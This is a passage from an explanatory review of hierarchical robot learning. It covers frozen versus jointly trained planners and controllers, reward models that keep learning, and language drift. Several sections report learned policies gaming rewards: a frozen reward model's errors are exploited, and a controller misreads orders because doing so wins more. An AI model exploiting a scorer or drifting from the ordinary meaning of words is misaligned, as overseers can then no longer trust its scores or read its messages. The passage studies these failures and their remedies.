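In *Beyond Flat Policies*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the controller to a fixed planner. They trained a planner to write short subgoals, froze it, and then used reinforcement learning to train the controller under its instructions. The controller had originally learned from complete tasks such as "put the bowl in the drawer", so a subgoal like "approach the bowl" was unfamiliar. If it began reinforcement learning without first studying demonstrations split into subgoals, its success rate started much lower and never caught up with that of a controller that had studied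 them.

The full system succeeded in 98% of the long LIBERO tasks. In the Goal tasks, where a robot can't tell from the scene what to do, it succeeded in only 84.4%, compared with 90.6% for an improved OpenVLA controller without a planner. The systems were trained differently, so the planner may not be the cause of the lower score.

Kong and colleagues give two reasons for freezing the planner. The reward arrives only at the end of an attempt, so it doesn't show whether the plan or the movement was at fault. Changing the planner would also change the subgoals the controller had just learned to follow. Both reasons are plausible, but Kong and colleagues didn't test a version in which the planner kept learning.

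Joint training doesn't always remove these losses. Xie and colleagues trained their planner and controller together, and the controller still ignored its waypoints. Joint training makes a controller use the planner's message only if using it improves the training score.

### Reward models that keep learning

Training against a frozen reward model can make its rare errors common, as in the any-drawer example. Updating the reward model on recent attempts can correct errors that rarely appeared in the original data.

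*Cooper* (2025) compares frozen and updated reward models for a language model learning mathematics. With the frozen reward model, accuracy on a set of test problems dropped from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while the reward rose to nearly 1. When the reward model was trained alongside the language model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and final accuracy was 58.05%, almost the same as the peak with the frozen reward model. The updates therefore mainly prevented a collapse in accuracy. Rewards from fixed rules also prevented it.

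In robotics, Guo and colleagues updated the network that generates practice videos for the policy. This network can mislead the policy much as a reward model can, by showing success where the real robot would fail. They replayed 50 recorded movements in the network and compared the results with what had happened in reality. After training only on expert demonstrations, the network showed 11 of the 20 real failures as successes. After training on the policy's own attempts as well, it showed only 1 of the 20 as a success, but it showed 4 of the 30 real successes as failures, up from 2.

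The policy trained with these videos improved by 11.6 percentage points more than one that imitated only its successful real attempts. This comparison shows the value of the generated videos but doesn't isolate the value of updating the network, because the researchers didn't train a policy with the outdated network.

A reward model's training data matters as much as how often the model is trained. Guo and colleagues used real outcomes that people had labelled. If a reward model learns from the same faulty reward as the policy, fresh data won't help. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) freezes the reward model in one comparison for this reason, since a model that kept learning would learn to predict the bonus for cheating. Freezing was enough where early training had captured the true reward. In a grid world with a supervisor who is sometimes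 absent, early training had not captured it, and true performance collapsed.

The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends updating the evaluator along with the policy, but warns that the two can converge on a new form of cheating that is harder to detect.

### When words change their meaning

If a planner and controller learn only from final success, they can start using words in their messages in ways that don't match the words' ordinary meaning. Researchers call this *language drift* or semantic drift. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, measured it in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and attack each other's bases.

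Their planner chose from 500 instructions that human players had used often, and a controller carried them out. Both first learned by imitating records of people playing in pairs. The researchers then trained them together, with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing or drawing, and the win rate rose from 30.3% to 65.7%. When they paired the new controller with the original planner, which still used words as people did, the pair won 48.4% of games. With three times as much training, the jointly trained pair won 86.9%, and the new controller with the original planner won 59.2%.

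The original planner was also a weaker strategist, so drift doesn't explain the whole gap. More direct evidence of drift comes from giving the controller orders to build particular units and recording what it built. When told to build a swordman, it sometimes built a spearman. Spearmen are slightly stronger overall in this game, so a controller that misread the order won more often, and training reinforced the mistake.

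A small model shows how drift can happen even when neither choice is better. Suppose users want the upper and middle drawers equally often. The planner writes the right word with probability $\alpha$, and the controller opens the named drawer with probability $\kappa$. The robot succeeds if both are right or both are wrong:

$$J=\alpha\kappa+(1-\alpha)(1-\kappa),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\kappa}=2\alpha-1,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\alpha}=2\kappa-1 .$$

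If $\alpha=0.3$ and $\kappa=0.6$, the controller's slope is −0.4, so training makes the controller less literal. The planner's slope is +0.2, so it gets better at choosing words, but more slowly than the controller changes. Jacob and colleagues proved that the meanings swap whenever $\alpha+\kappa<1$. After the swap, the robot succeeds every time with its own planner, but opens the upper drawer whenever a person says "middle".

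A planner that usually writes the right word avoids this kind of drift, but the problem seen in MiniRTS can still occur, where one misunderstanding earned more reward than the correct reading. In the drawer task, a reward that accepts any drawer would create the same pressure. HIRO avoids this pressure because its controller gets a separate reward for reaching the exact target, whatever happens in the larger task.

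As a remedy, Jacob and colleagues trained one controller on several versions of the game, each with its own planner and different strengths for the units. A misreading that helps in one version can then hurt in another. Paired with the original planner, this controller won 60.7% of games and built the wrong unit less often. But it had played three times as many games in total, and a controller with that much practice in a single version won 59.2%, so extra practice may explain most of the improvement in win rate.

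### What separation preserves

If a planner writes "open the upper drawer" when the user wanted the middle one, a person can spot the mistake before the robot moves. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) lists readable messages as a feature that distinguishes such systems from those whose components exchange internal signals. Reading the messages helps only as long as the controller gives the words their usual meaning. The instructions in MiniRTS were still ordinary English after joint training, so a person reading them would have noticed nothing wrong.

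Developers can also test and replace separate components one at a time. *Harness VLA* (2026) leaves its VLA frozen and uses it only for movements that involve contact, while a language-model agent plans the rest and checks the results. The paper argues that reliability can come from these checks as well as from a stronger controller, but lists the lack of joint fine-tuning as a limitation. *HiVLA* (2026) separates planning from control to preserve the planner's reasoning ability, and reports a 37.7% improvement over π0 in simulation. HiVLA and π0 differ in many other ways, so that figure doesn't measure the benefit of separation.

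When a planner and controller have adapted to each other, replacing the planner may require retraining the controller, and a good result for the pair is weak evidence of how well either works alone.

Finally, a reward can serve as an independent check on the policy if the policy has had no influence on it. If the policy's training also changes the reward model, a higher score could mean that the behaviour improved or that the scoring became more lenient. Some faults can be fixed without losing this independence. Re-rendering the drawer videos, for example, changed the input to a frozen reward model. When a reward model needs to keep learning, a developer can reserve some human-labelled attempts that neither network trains on. Similarly, a developer can check a jointly trained planner and controller by having a person give the instructions and seeing whether "middle" still opens the middle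 drawer.
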